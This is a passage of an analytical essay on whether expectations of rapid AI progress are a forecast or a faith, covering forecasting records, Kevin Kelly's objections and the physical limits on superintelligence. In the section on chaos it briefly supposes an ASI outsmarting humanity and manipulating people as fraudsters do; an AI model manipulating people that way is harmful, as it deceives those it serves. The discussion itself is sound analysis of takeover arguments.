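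The best evidence for the bundle concerns recruitment. Sam Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI researchers, many with ties to effective altruism, then founded Anthropic with money from backers in the same movement. According to Globaia's outline of the bundle, many LessWrong members concluded that working on AI was the most good a well-trained mind could do. Some of the people who built the industry therefore came to it through Yudkowsky, who now opposes it and argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes the same point more harshly, saying that those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

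The claim that these people share a faith is more doubtful. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the framework is "highly polemical" and leaves out strands of AI's history that don't fit. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects to being grouped with the investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety campaigners expect it to kill everybody or make them immortal. Torres replies that such quarrels are family disputes, and counts even effective accelerationism, a movement founded partly to mock effective altruism, as part of the family. If agreement and bitter disagreement are both signs of a shared religion, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against one, which is the same fault critics find in believers.

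Brennan grants some of the resemblance to religion, remarking that Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran. Brennan describes parties in the San Francisco area at which half the guests think the other half is "driving humanity extinct". Such a community puts plenty of pressure on its members, but in opposite directions. People in the dispute also use the religious label to attack their opponents. After a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's gate in 2026, Andreessen blamed an "apocalypse cult", although safety campaigners had overwhelmingly condemned the attack.

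### Promises that help to fulfil themselves

Sociologists who study new technologies can explain belief in rapid AI progress without appealing to religion. A promise about a technology attracts money and people, which make the promise more likely to come true. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes this process for AGI. Founders promise something grand and vague, so investors with different hopes can all back it, and failure is harder to see than it would be for a narrowly defined product. Venture capitalists depend on a few enormous successes, so they would rather risk a loss than miss one. Their money pays for visible progress, which makes the original promise more believable to the next investor. In April 2025, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in this way, at a valuation of $300 billion.

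Belsunces Gonçalves calls the hype about AGI "deep hype" because it promises that AGI will transform civilisation at some undefined time, which is almost impossible to check now. Ordinary hype, by contrast, ends in disappointment when the product arrives. People disagree about what AGI is, what it would be for, when it will come and how it would make money, and each of these uncertainties helps sustain belief in the promise.

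This is a plausible account of why investors can keep paying without proof, but it is theoretical. Belsunces Gonçalves works from selected statements by industry leaders and doesn't measure how investors decide. Some of those statements are vaguer than others. Altman's 2024 estimate of a "few thousand days" to superintelligence could mean eight years or nearly twenty. But in 2011 Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028, and anyone will be able to check in two years whether it has.

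Hype of this kind differs from religion in that investors' belief in AI can help cause what they believe in, while belief in the Rapture can't. A forecast that comes true with the help of $40 billion is weaker evidence of foresight than a correct forecast of an eclipse. But money doesn't guarantee the result. Companies also spent tens of billions of dollars on the metaverse, a virtual world in which people were supposed to work and play, and most people didn't use it.

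In October 2025, Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review instead called AGI the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time. He argued that the idea is flexible and outlives its failed predictions, and that believers treat it as a truth others can't yet see. The comparison fits people who keep moving the date without explaining why. It fits the industry less well, because conspiracy theories normally involve secret plotters and AI companies announce their plans publicly. Doubters can also benefit from a vague definition. Kevin Kelly, a sceptic, complained in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that people keep redefining AI to make it harder, "which imprisons it in the future".

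### Who expects rapid progress

Surveys suggest that AI researchers as a group are closer to doubting rapid progress than to holding it as a creed. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The median answer was about 2054. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026.

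Benjamin Todd compared several groups' expectations of AI progress with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd reckons that someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

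A few people close to the work have the strongest expectations of rapid progress. They have the most money at stake, and they also see unreleased models first. Either fact could explain their optimism. Their record over this period suggests that it rested at least partly on knowledge, though a longer record would help rule out luck.

### Kelly's argument, premise by premise

The comparison with religion was already familiar to programmers before the present boom. In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, Maciej Cegłowski, who ran a bookmarking website, described the singularity as a faith for atheists, who imagine building a god instead of starting with belief in one. He advised his audience to look at the idea's effect on its believers as well as at their arguments. That is good advice for dealing with a cult recruiter, but it would not have helped a listener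 much in predicting what AI could do ten years later.

Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, turned the comparison into an argument in 2017. Kelly lists five assumptions behind the fear of a takeover by superhuman AI:

1. AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate.
2. People will make it a general-purpose intelligence like their own.
3. Human intelligence can run on silicon.
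4. Intelligence can grow without limit.
5. An exploding superintelligence could solve most of humanity's problems.

He finds no evidence for any of them and concludes that the belief they support is "more akin to a religious belief". Some of his objections have held up better than others in the nine years of AI development since then.

Kelly took exponential growth to mean that AI doubles in power at some regular interval, and he could find no sign of it. He said only the inputs were growing that fast. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability took exponentially more effort to add. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, has since produced roughly the kind of measure Kelly wanted. It estimates the length of task an AI can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs for the same task. By 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the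 growth of this figure at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. A task that takes twice as long doesn't need twice the intelligence, so METR isn't measuring intelligence itself, but it has found a regular doubling in a useful ability.

Kelly's deeper objection to the first assumption was that intelligence has no single scale. A squirrel remembers where it left thousands of acorns, and nobody can rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. This objection has held up well, since a single number for a model's intelligence would hide most of the variation in what it can do. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AIs can handle programming jobs around 20 times longer than METR's figures suggest when checking the results is easy and takes few resources. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, they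 can handle jobs only a half to a third as long as those figures suggest.

Kelly argued from engineering that nobody can optimise everything at once, so a "do everything" mind will always lose to specialised ones. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that specialists had failed to prove since 1859, is a counterexample. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Claude is a generalist that also writes software and drafts emails. Alpöge, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*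 (November 2026), describes guiding the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. A specialist and a generalist therefore produced the proof together, but Kelly's rule would not have led anyone to expect it. His narrower claim, that no one system will beat people at everything, is still true of the models of 2026, which get some easy questions wrong.

Kelly argues that a computer can imitate any other only if time and memory are unlimited, and that in real time a mind running on silicon will think differently from one in living tissue. He may well be right, and that would be a problem for Kurzweil, who hopes to move human minds into machines. But it makes little difference to a forecast of superintelligence, because the term is defined by what a system can do. A system could meet that definition without thinking as people do, just as aeroplanes, in Kelly's own example, fly without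 flapping their wings.

Rejecting the fourth assumption undermines few forecasts, since hardly any require unlimited intelligence. Kelly observes that temperature, space and speed are all finite, infers that reason is finite too, and asks why the limit could not be humans themselves. Humans are not the limit in mathematics, at least, since AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, as Todd recounts. A limit far above the best mathematicians would still leave room for superintelligence.

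Kelly's last and best objection is to "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. Cells take time to divide and physicists need colliders, so even a brilliant machine would have to wait for experiments. AI's successes in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, do not answer this objection, because thinking alone achieves more in mathematics than in any other subject. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

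Kelly's conclusion would not follow even if all five of his objections had held up, because a lack of evidence for a belief doesn't show that people would keep it against the evidence. He also admits that he could be wrong and that the chance of a singularity is "greater than zero". His essay closes with a comparison to the cargo cults of Micronesia, whose members kept waiting for wartime aircraft to return with more goods. That comparison was stronger in 2017, before any of the AI advances that believers expected had arrived.

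### Origins, motives and track records

Where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accepted the ring because it explained their results. Some critics nevertheless judge an idea by its history. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, argues that the apocalypse AI experts foresee is "no different than the ones of yesteryears", and that the warnings are therefore of less concern to policymakers than to students of repressed anxieties.

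The history still matters a little. If people find a story persuasive because it is familiar, the number of people who believe it is poor evidence for it. Every past prediction of the end of the world has also failed, which is a reason to begin with a low estimate for the next one. But it is hard to decide which past predictions to count, and AI forecasts would seem more likely to succeed if they were grouped with forecasts of computing power instead of prophecies of doom.

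Arguments from motive are weak because everyone has motives. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that AI is a normal technology, whose effects will take decades to spread. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they call the essay that set out this view the most influential thing either had done. They renamed their newsletter after it and planned a book. The view gives them an audience, a brand and an income, as well as what they themselves call a worldview. None of this shows that they are wrong, just as an OpenAI engineer's share options don't show that the engineer is wrong.

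Motives are also easy to misread. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten had assumed that some forecasters predicted early AGI because they wanted to live to see it. He later concluded that their estimates had been too late, that adjusting for people's supposed motives had misled him more often than it helped, and that track records were a better guide.

Even Todd, an enthusiast, underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by the following September. He also predicted 23% on a programming test by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July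 of that year.

There are two reasons for caution about Todd's scoring. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism and steers people towards work on AI safety, so Torres would count him as part of the family of movements that Torres describes. He also scored the forecasts in October, when a prediction for December could already have proved too low but could not yet have proved too high.

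Other tallies are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, at 40% against an actual score of 40.7%. The forecast for simple computer tasks was too low, at 60% against 72.6%, and the one for a cybersecurity test was about 20 points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges the predictions that 352 AI scientists made about 32 milestones, six years before ChatGPT, to be "just right" on the broadest summary. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI's future, concludes that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. The typical forecaster did not expect much more than AI delivered in any of these cases. This counts against the idea that quasi-religious enthusiasm has carried the experts away, though it doesn't show whether the most extreme enthusiasts were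 right.

### Telling a forecast from a faith

An outsider can check whether someone gave a date for their prediction, said beforehand what would show them to be wrong, and changed their mind if the prediction failed, but can't see how firmly they hold the belief.

Writers on failed predictions often cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group that expected a flood and rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, when neither came, the members believed more strongly and began to seek converts. In 2025 the researcher Thomas Kelly published *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, based on newly opened archives. He found that the group had sought converts before the date, that it soon gave up both recruiting and the belief afterwards, and that Festinger's team had interfered in events. If he is right,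 the case gives no reason to expect AI enthusiasts to believe more strongly when a predicted date passes. It would also show that religious people can give up a failed prediction, so it matters how AI forecasters revise their predictions as well as whether they do.

Some forecasts in the industry are too vague to be proved wrong. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but he has to work out for himself what would make it true or false. He thinks it is unlikely to come true. He belongs to a circle of people who take rapid progress seriously, and others in it also doubt the shortest timelines. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the odds of fully automated AI research before 2028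 because progress that year had not been unusually fast.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published in April 2025, gives critics much more detail to challenge. It tells a story, largely month by month, in which an imaginary company called OpenBrain automates its own research and reaches superintelligence around the end of 2027. Lifland said in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, knowing that each detail made the whole story less likely to be right. The overall pace followed Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing, but by publication his estimate had moved a year later, to 2028.

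In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) publicly graded their own forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, judging that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed in the story. The revenue comparison below comes from Todd, and the rest comes from the August update.

| What *AI 2027* had for 2026 | What had happened |
|---|---|
| The leading company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year by September | Anthropic was earning at about $65 billion |
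| China's government merges the country's AI projects | No sign of it |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | About four months on one index, which may understate the gap |
| The leading company is secure against crime syndicates and insiders | Not yet, by the authors' reading |
| AI becomes much more prominent in public opinion | No change in the survey they had chosen, their biggest error |

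Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, also admits in a comment on its blog that they started with too high an estimate of how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, because METR had not yet published its study of the question.

Their forecasts have moved both earlier and later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define an automated coder as an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. They changed their forecasts mainly because the length of tasks AI could complete had been growing faster than they expected.

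By August they had a simple way to calculate the date. They defined "uplift" as the factor by which AI speeds up programming, and assumed that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028.

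Anyone can inspect such a calculation and see how much depends on the inputs. If the present uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation would give 2030. Kokotajlo was struck that his three forecasting methods gave almost the same answer, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he guessed the inputs to all three and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that its authors may have leaned subconsciously towards what they already believed.

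In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They acknowledged this, listed possible reasons for the failure, and now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027.

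The forecasters gave dates and numbers, recorded their misses and changed their estimates for reasons that others can dispute, which is how people behave when they care about being right. A sceptic can still point out that their latest revision returns to the year they started with, and that it rests largely on METR's estimate for a single company, which METR thought could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

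They are weaker on saying what would prove them wrong. They ask whether events are roughly following the story and, if so, at what speed. A world that moved at a tenth of the predicted speed could still count as following it. Since August, their forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. This assumption is reasonable and openly stated, but they are also campaigning for a slowdown, and if they succeed, nobody will ever know whether the forecast was right. Jonah's prophecy that Nineveh would be destroyed had the same problem, because the people repented and the city survived.

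Sceptics have to meet the same standard. Kelly named discoveries that would change his mind, such as a universal measure of intelligence, but his main prediction, that there will be many specialised minds but no superhuman one, has no date. The psychologist Gary Marcus has made a prediction that is easier to check. In December 2024 he publicly bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027.

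Marcus has also been clearly wrong. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that AI went on to make, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd. One wrong prediction doesn't make Marcus a dogmatist, and Kokotajlo isn't one just because he predicted a Chinese merger that hasn't happened. Marcus's bet with Brundage has a year left.

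## What physics allows a superintelligence to do

Kevin Kelly may well be right that reason has a limit, but that doesn't establish where it is. Physicists and computer scientists have worked out several bounds that apply to any machine, however intelligent, and some of these bounds are numerical. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists the main ones and describes ASI as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". The paper came from Google DeepMind, so sceptics aren't the only people who accept the bounds. Forecasts depend on how far above human ability the bounds lie.

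### Power

An AI runs on a computer, and a computer turns the electricity it uses into heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that some of this heat is unavoidable. When a machine resets a bit to 0, its memory no longer shows whether the bit was 0 or 1. But the laws that govern particles never turn two different states into the same state, so the difference must pass into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Erasing one bit produces at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

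Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when they wrote, performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations on 16-bit numbers per joule. Each operation therefore takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, some 240 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers erases perhaps 20 bits, so the chip still uses more than ten million times the minimum for that operation. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits on this scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". It also gives the power of a human brain as about 20 watts; an H100 draws 700 watts, about 35 times as much.

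Today's CMOS chips will stop becoming more efficient well before they reach Landauer's bound. A transistor needs perhaps ten to a hundred times the minimum energy to hold its state reliably despite thermal noise, and charging the wires between transistors takes additional energy. Ho and colleagues estimated the limit by repeatedly drawing random values from a range for each uncertain quantity, such as 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per operation. Their middle estimate is that CMOS chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100. The standard deviation is a factor of five, so 40 or 1,000 times would not be surprising.

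Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, not to computing as such. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing and so need not produce heat. Seth Lloyd adds in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that a real machine makes errors, and that removing them produces heat. Nobody has yet built a reversible computer that could replace an AI chip.

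Quantum mechanics limits the speed of even a computer that wastes no energy. According to a theorem Lloyd uses, a system with average energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another, and so perform an operation, at most 2E/πħ times a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Lloyd imagines an "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram and uses all of its mass as energy. By E = mc² that is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the work among more processors doesn't help, since each then has less energy and runs more slowly. In a volume of one litre, the laptop could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

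This laptop would be a plasma at roughly a billion degrees, which Lloyd likens to a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting its errors alone would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. He says there is no guarantee that anyone will reach these limits. He gives a lower figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter, about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, assuming that most of its roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei each store a bit and switch 10¹⁵ times a second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, each worth several thousand of Lloyd's elementary steps, so the kilogram would do the work of more than 10²¹ H100s.

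In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, Dan Roberts, a physicist who became an AI researcher, uses limits like these to argue against the more extreme predictions about AI. He thinks that people who regard AI as a mysterious black box end up treating it as magic, and so worry about anything that is logically possible, even if it is physically impossible. Sending a message faster than light, for example, involves no logical contradiction, but as far as physicists know, no machine could do it.

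To show that computing power can't be unlimited, he calculates how many AI chips it would take to form a black hole. A server with eight H100s weighs 130 kilograms and fills 0.15 cubic metres. A mass M forms a black hole if it fits within a radius of 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. That radius grows in proportion to the number of servers, while the radius of the pile grows only as the cube root of that number, so a large enough pile would collapse. With these figures, that happens at around 10³⁷ chips.

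The calculation is correct, but the pile of servers would weigh about 150 million times as much as the Sun and reach from the Sun to the asteroid belt. The builders would run out of material in the solar system long before the pile became a black hole, and they could avoid the collapse anyway by spacing the servers further apart. The calculation rules out infinite computing power, but not anything that an AI company might try to build.

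Roberts more or less concedes this. He lists some godlike powers people attribute to AI and asks whether any of them would be possible with 10³⁷ chips but not with 10³⁶. He sees no clear reason why physics would rule out an oracle that can reason about all human knowledge, or a machine that solves science. He says he doesn't know about an AI that makes artificial life over the internet, or one that simulates people so exactly that they can't tell whether they are the simulation. He concludes that the limits probably matter if one imagines AI as an infinitely powerful god, but probably don't if one imagines it as even the most transformative technology. This is a good argument against omnipotence, but it does little to answer most people who fear AI, because a machine could do terrible harm with finite power.

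Heat would limit a machine on Earth much sooner than gravity would. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) explains why even an inexhaustible source of energy wouldn't remove this limit. The energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. At an average surface temperature of 373 kelvins, the boiling point of water, the Earth would radiate 2.8 times as much heat as it does now at about 288 kelvins. If the atmosphere kept trapping the same share of heat, people would boil the oceans by using roughly 10,000 times as much energy as today from sources such as nuclear fusion. The planet would become unbearably hot long before that. An AI could escape this limit by moving its computers into space, but that would be expensive.

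### Knowledge

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to it, and that it would see the future as plainly as the past. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reply that it would also need perfect measurements, which nobody can make. Small errors often don't matter, but in a chaotic system they grow exponentially, and many of the systems people care about are chaotic.

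Weather is the usual example of how chaos limits prediction. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. After t days, an initial error e has grown to e × 2^(t/2), and the forecast is useless once the error passes some threshold. Halving the initial error extends the forecast by two days, however accurate the instruments already were. Each thousandfold improvement in measurement therefore adds about 20 days, since it amounts to about ten halvings (2¹⁰ is 1,024). To see a whole year further ahead, meteorologists would need measurements about 10⁵⁵ times better, which is far beyond what quantum mechanics permits. The real atmosphere is even harder to predict, because errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large storms.

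*chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives an example in which errors grow faster. Each time a pinball hits a disk, the uncertainty in its position increases about fivefold. At that rate, an error the width of an atom grows to more than a centimetre after twelve bounces.

The same essay accepts these limits but argues that they wouldn't stop an ASI from outsmarting humanity. Pinball players can't predict the ball twelve bounces ahead either, but they keep it in play by watching it and using the flippers. A LessWrong commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly argues that a capable system would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. The commenter also objects that Heninger and Johnson conflate the claim that an ASI would know everything, which chaos refutes, with the claim that there is a lot of room above human ability, which chaos leaves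 open.

Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important parts of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for an ASI to gain precise, long-term control over a person. They present this as an unsolved problem, since researchers have found chaos in single neurons and small networks but don't know how much it affects behaviour. But manipulation doesn't usually need such precision. Fraudsters can't predict what any one victim will do next year, but they make a living by trying many people and adjusting to each reply.

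In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever, even though each case has a definite answer. The proof holds however clever the deciding program is, so it also applies to an ASI.

Many more problems are solvable in principle but seem to take impossibly long. One is 3SAT, in which a puzzle consists of yes-or-no variables and a list of rules. Each rule lists a value for each of three variables, and at least one of the three must have its listed value. A proposed answer is easy to check but may be hard to find, because 300 variables can be set in about 10⁹⁰ ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves all such puzzles quickly, but nobody has proved it. A proof either way would settle the P versus NP problem.

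In October 2026 AI showed the risk of treating such beliefs as limits when it refuted three hardness assumptions within a month. The best known was the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, which held that the time needed to solve 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Bill Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), in Computational Complexity, includes notes from two years earlier on why he expected the three problems to stay hard. One reason was that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, though he admitted at the time that this was not mathematical evidence.

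In practice the problems are about as hard as before. One of them, 3SUM, is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The best methods took about n² steps until Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponent to 1.9992 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). On a list of a trillion numbers that would save about 2%, before counting any extra work the new method needs. The gap between theory and practice is wider for 3SAT. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of the new type gain nothing on general puzzles with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number with more than 1,800 digits. A weaker hypothesis also survives. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), Brunner, Demaine and colleagues consider it still plausible that no method can solve 3SAT with n variables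 in 2 to the power n^c steps, for any fixed c below 1.

Brute force is hopeless against problems of this size. A room-temperature machine that erased one bit for each 256-bit encryption key it tried would need more than 10⁵⁶ joules to try them all, while the Sun will emit only about 10⁴⁴ joules in its lifetime. An ASI would have to find a weakness in the cipher or steal the key. For many other hard problems, it could settle for an approximate answer. As Genewein and colleagues note, results about hardness often describe the worst case, and approximate solutions can take far less computation. A delivery company, for example, can use a route that is nearly as short as the best one.

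Reasoning also cannot supply facts that are independent of everything the reasoner already knows, such as how many coins are in a stranger's pocket. AIXI is a theoretical ideal reasoner that considers every world a computer could simulate, gives simpler worlds more weight at the start, and revises the weights as evidence comes in. Genewein and colleagues treat it as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. Even AIXI starts without knowing which world it is in and has to try things out to learn. No computer could carry out its full calculation, so every real ASI would fall short of it.

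However, a good reasoner may need few observations. Each yes-or-no test can at best halve the number of remaining possibilities, so 20 tests that each do this are enough to pick out one possibility in a million. Human scientists rarely choose tests nearly that well. A machine that did could learn much more from the same number of experiments, though each experiment would still take time.

### Presence

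Uyar compared God's omnipresence with the reach of the internet, and a chatbot is already available almost anywhere with a signal. But a system spread across the planet can act as a single mind only if its parts exchange messages, and no message travels faster than light. The far side of the Earth is about 20,000 kilometres away over the surface, so a round trip takes light about 0.13 seconds. In glass fibre, which slows light by about a third, it takes 0.2 seconds.

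An H100's clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, so a chip would wait about 240 million ticks for an answer from the other side of the world. According to Ho and colleagues, light travels only 16 centimetres during each tick. Delays matter even inside a data centre. Roberts points out that the typical distance between chips grows with the square root of the floor area, so a bigger machine is slower whenever distant chips have to exchange data.

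People take about a fifth of a second to react to a flash of light, so they would hardly notice the delay if a system answered from another continent, and it would seem to be in the room. An AI could also be in many places at once by running identical copies, each with the same memories, wherever they were needed. Genewein and colleagues count this among the main advantages of digital minds over human ones. But anything a copy in London learned would take at least a twentieth of a second to reach a copy in Sydney.

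A mind spread over longer distances could not work as a single mind, because its parts would communicate too slowly. A signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion or so stars and that growth beyond it would be slow. A mind that needed the resources of many stars to reach a higher level of intelligence would have to wait a very long time.

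### How much room is left

Ian Hogarth's "infinite self-improvement" has a mathematical counterpart in some equations for an intelligence explosion. If a system's ability A grows at a rate of kA^r, where k is a constant, r = 1 gives exponential growth and any larger r takes A to infinity by a definite date. Ord shows that such an equation leaves out the fact that AI improves in rounds, in which people or machines design a new system, build it and use it to design the next. If every round takes at least a millisecond, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Ability could become infinite only if the length of the rounds shrank towards zero, which he thinks is very unlikely. He isn't sure that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while machines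 took over the research, continue at a fast but steady rate, and then level off.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) tried to estimate the limits of AI progress in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they called a "rough research note". It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They measure progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. If a new program gets the same result with half the computing, effective compute doubles.

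| Source of improvement | Room left, in orders of magnitude | How they derive it | Weakest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 13 | 5 to match the efficiency of human learning, then 4 to 12 to surpass it | The 4 to 12, from work not yet published |
| Chip technology | About 2 with present chips, about 6 in all | The 200-fold estimate for present chips, then Landauer's bound | That engineers could get close to the bound |
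| Chip production on Earth | About 5 | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold and total energy 3,000-fold | Both multipliers |
| Chip production in space | About 9 more | Solar collectors capture all the Sun's energy | That anyone could build them |

The software figure is the least certain. Davidson and colleagues estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations, and assumed that GPT-6, which did not exist when they wrote, would take 10²⁹ to train. If the operations are comparable, software could improve by five orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as a person. They then added 4 to 12 more because human learning is itself wasteful. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is poor, and their brains evolved through blind search. The figure of 13 is the midpoint of the resulting range, 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, whose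 ends differ by a factor of 100 million.

The chip figures rest on firmer physics but also on some guesses. The figure for chip technology assumes that a calculation with 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. Landauer's bound then allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. The figure for chip production starts from an estimate that AI uses 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and assumes that this share could rise to between 10% and 30%. The 3,000-fold increase in energy is generous, because even perfect solar panels would need about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth to supply it.

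Together, the estimates allow about 13 orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute from software alone, 19 with better chips, 24 with more chips on Earth and 33 with the whole output of the Sun. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold, or one order of magnitude, a year. At that pace it would take 24 years to reach the limit on Earth, though an intelligence explosion would reach it sooner. Even if Davidson and colleagues' estimates are ten orders of magnitude too high, physical limits are unlikely to invalidate a forecast about the next ten years.

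However, ability doesn't grow in proportion to computing. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that each new gain in ability may need exponentially more computing than the last. If so, 13 orders of magnitude more computing would bring steady progress rather than an explosion. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make present-day AI good at everything, because much of its recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answers. He also lists several reasons why progress might stop far below the limits of physics. The best possible neural network may be much worse than some undiscovered design, and the available data may lack much of what people know but never write down. These possible limits are serious reasons to doubt a particular forecast, but they concern today's technology, and a new invention could remove them.

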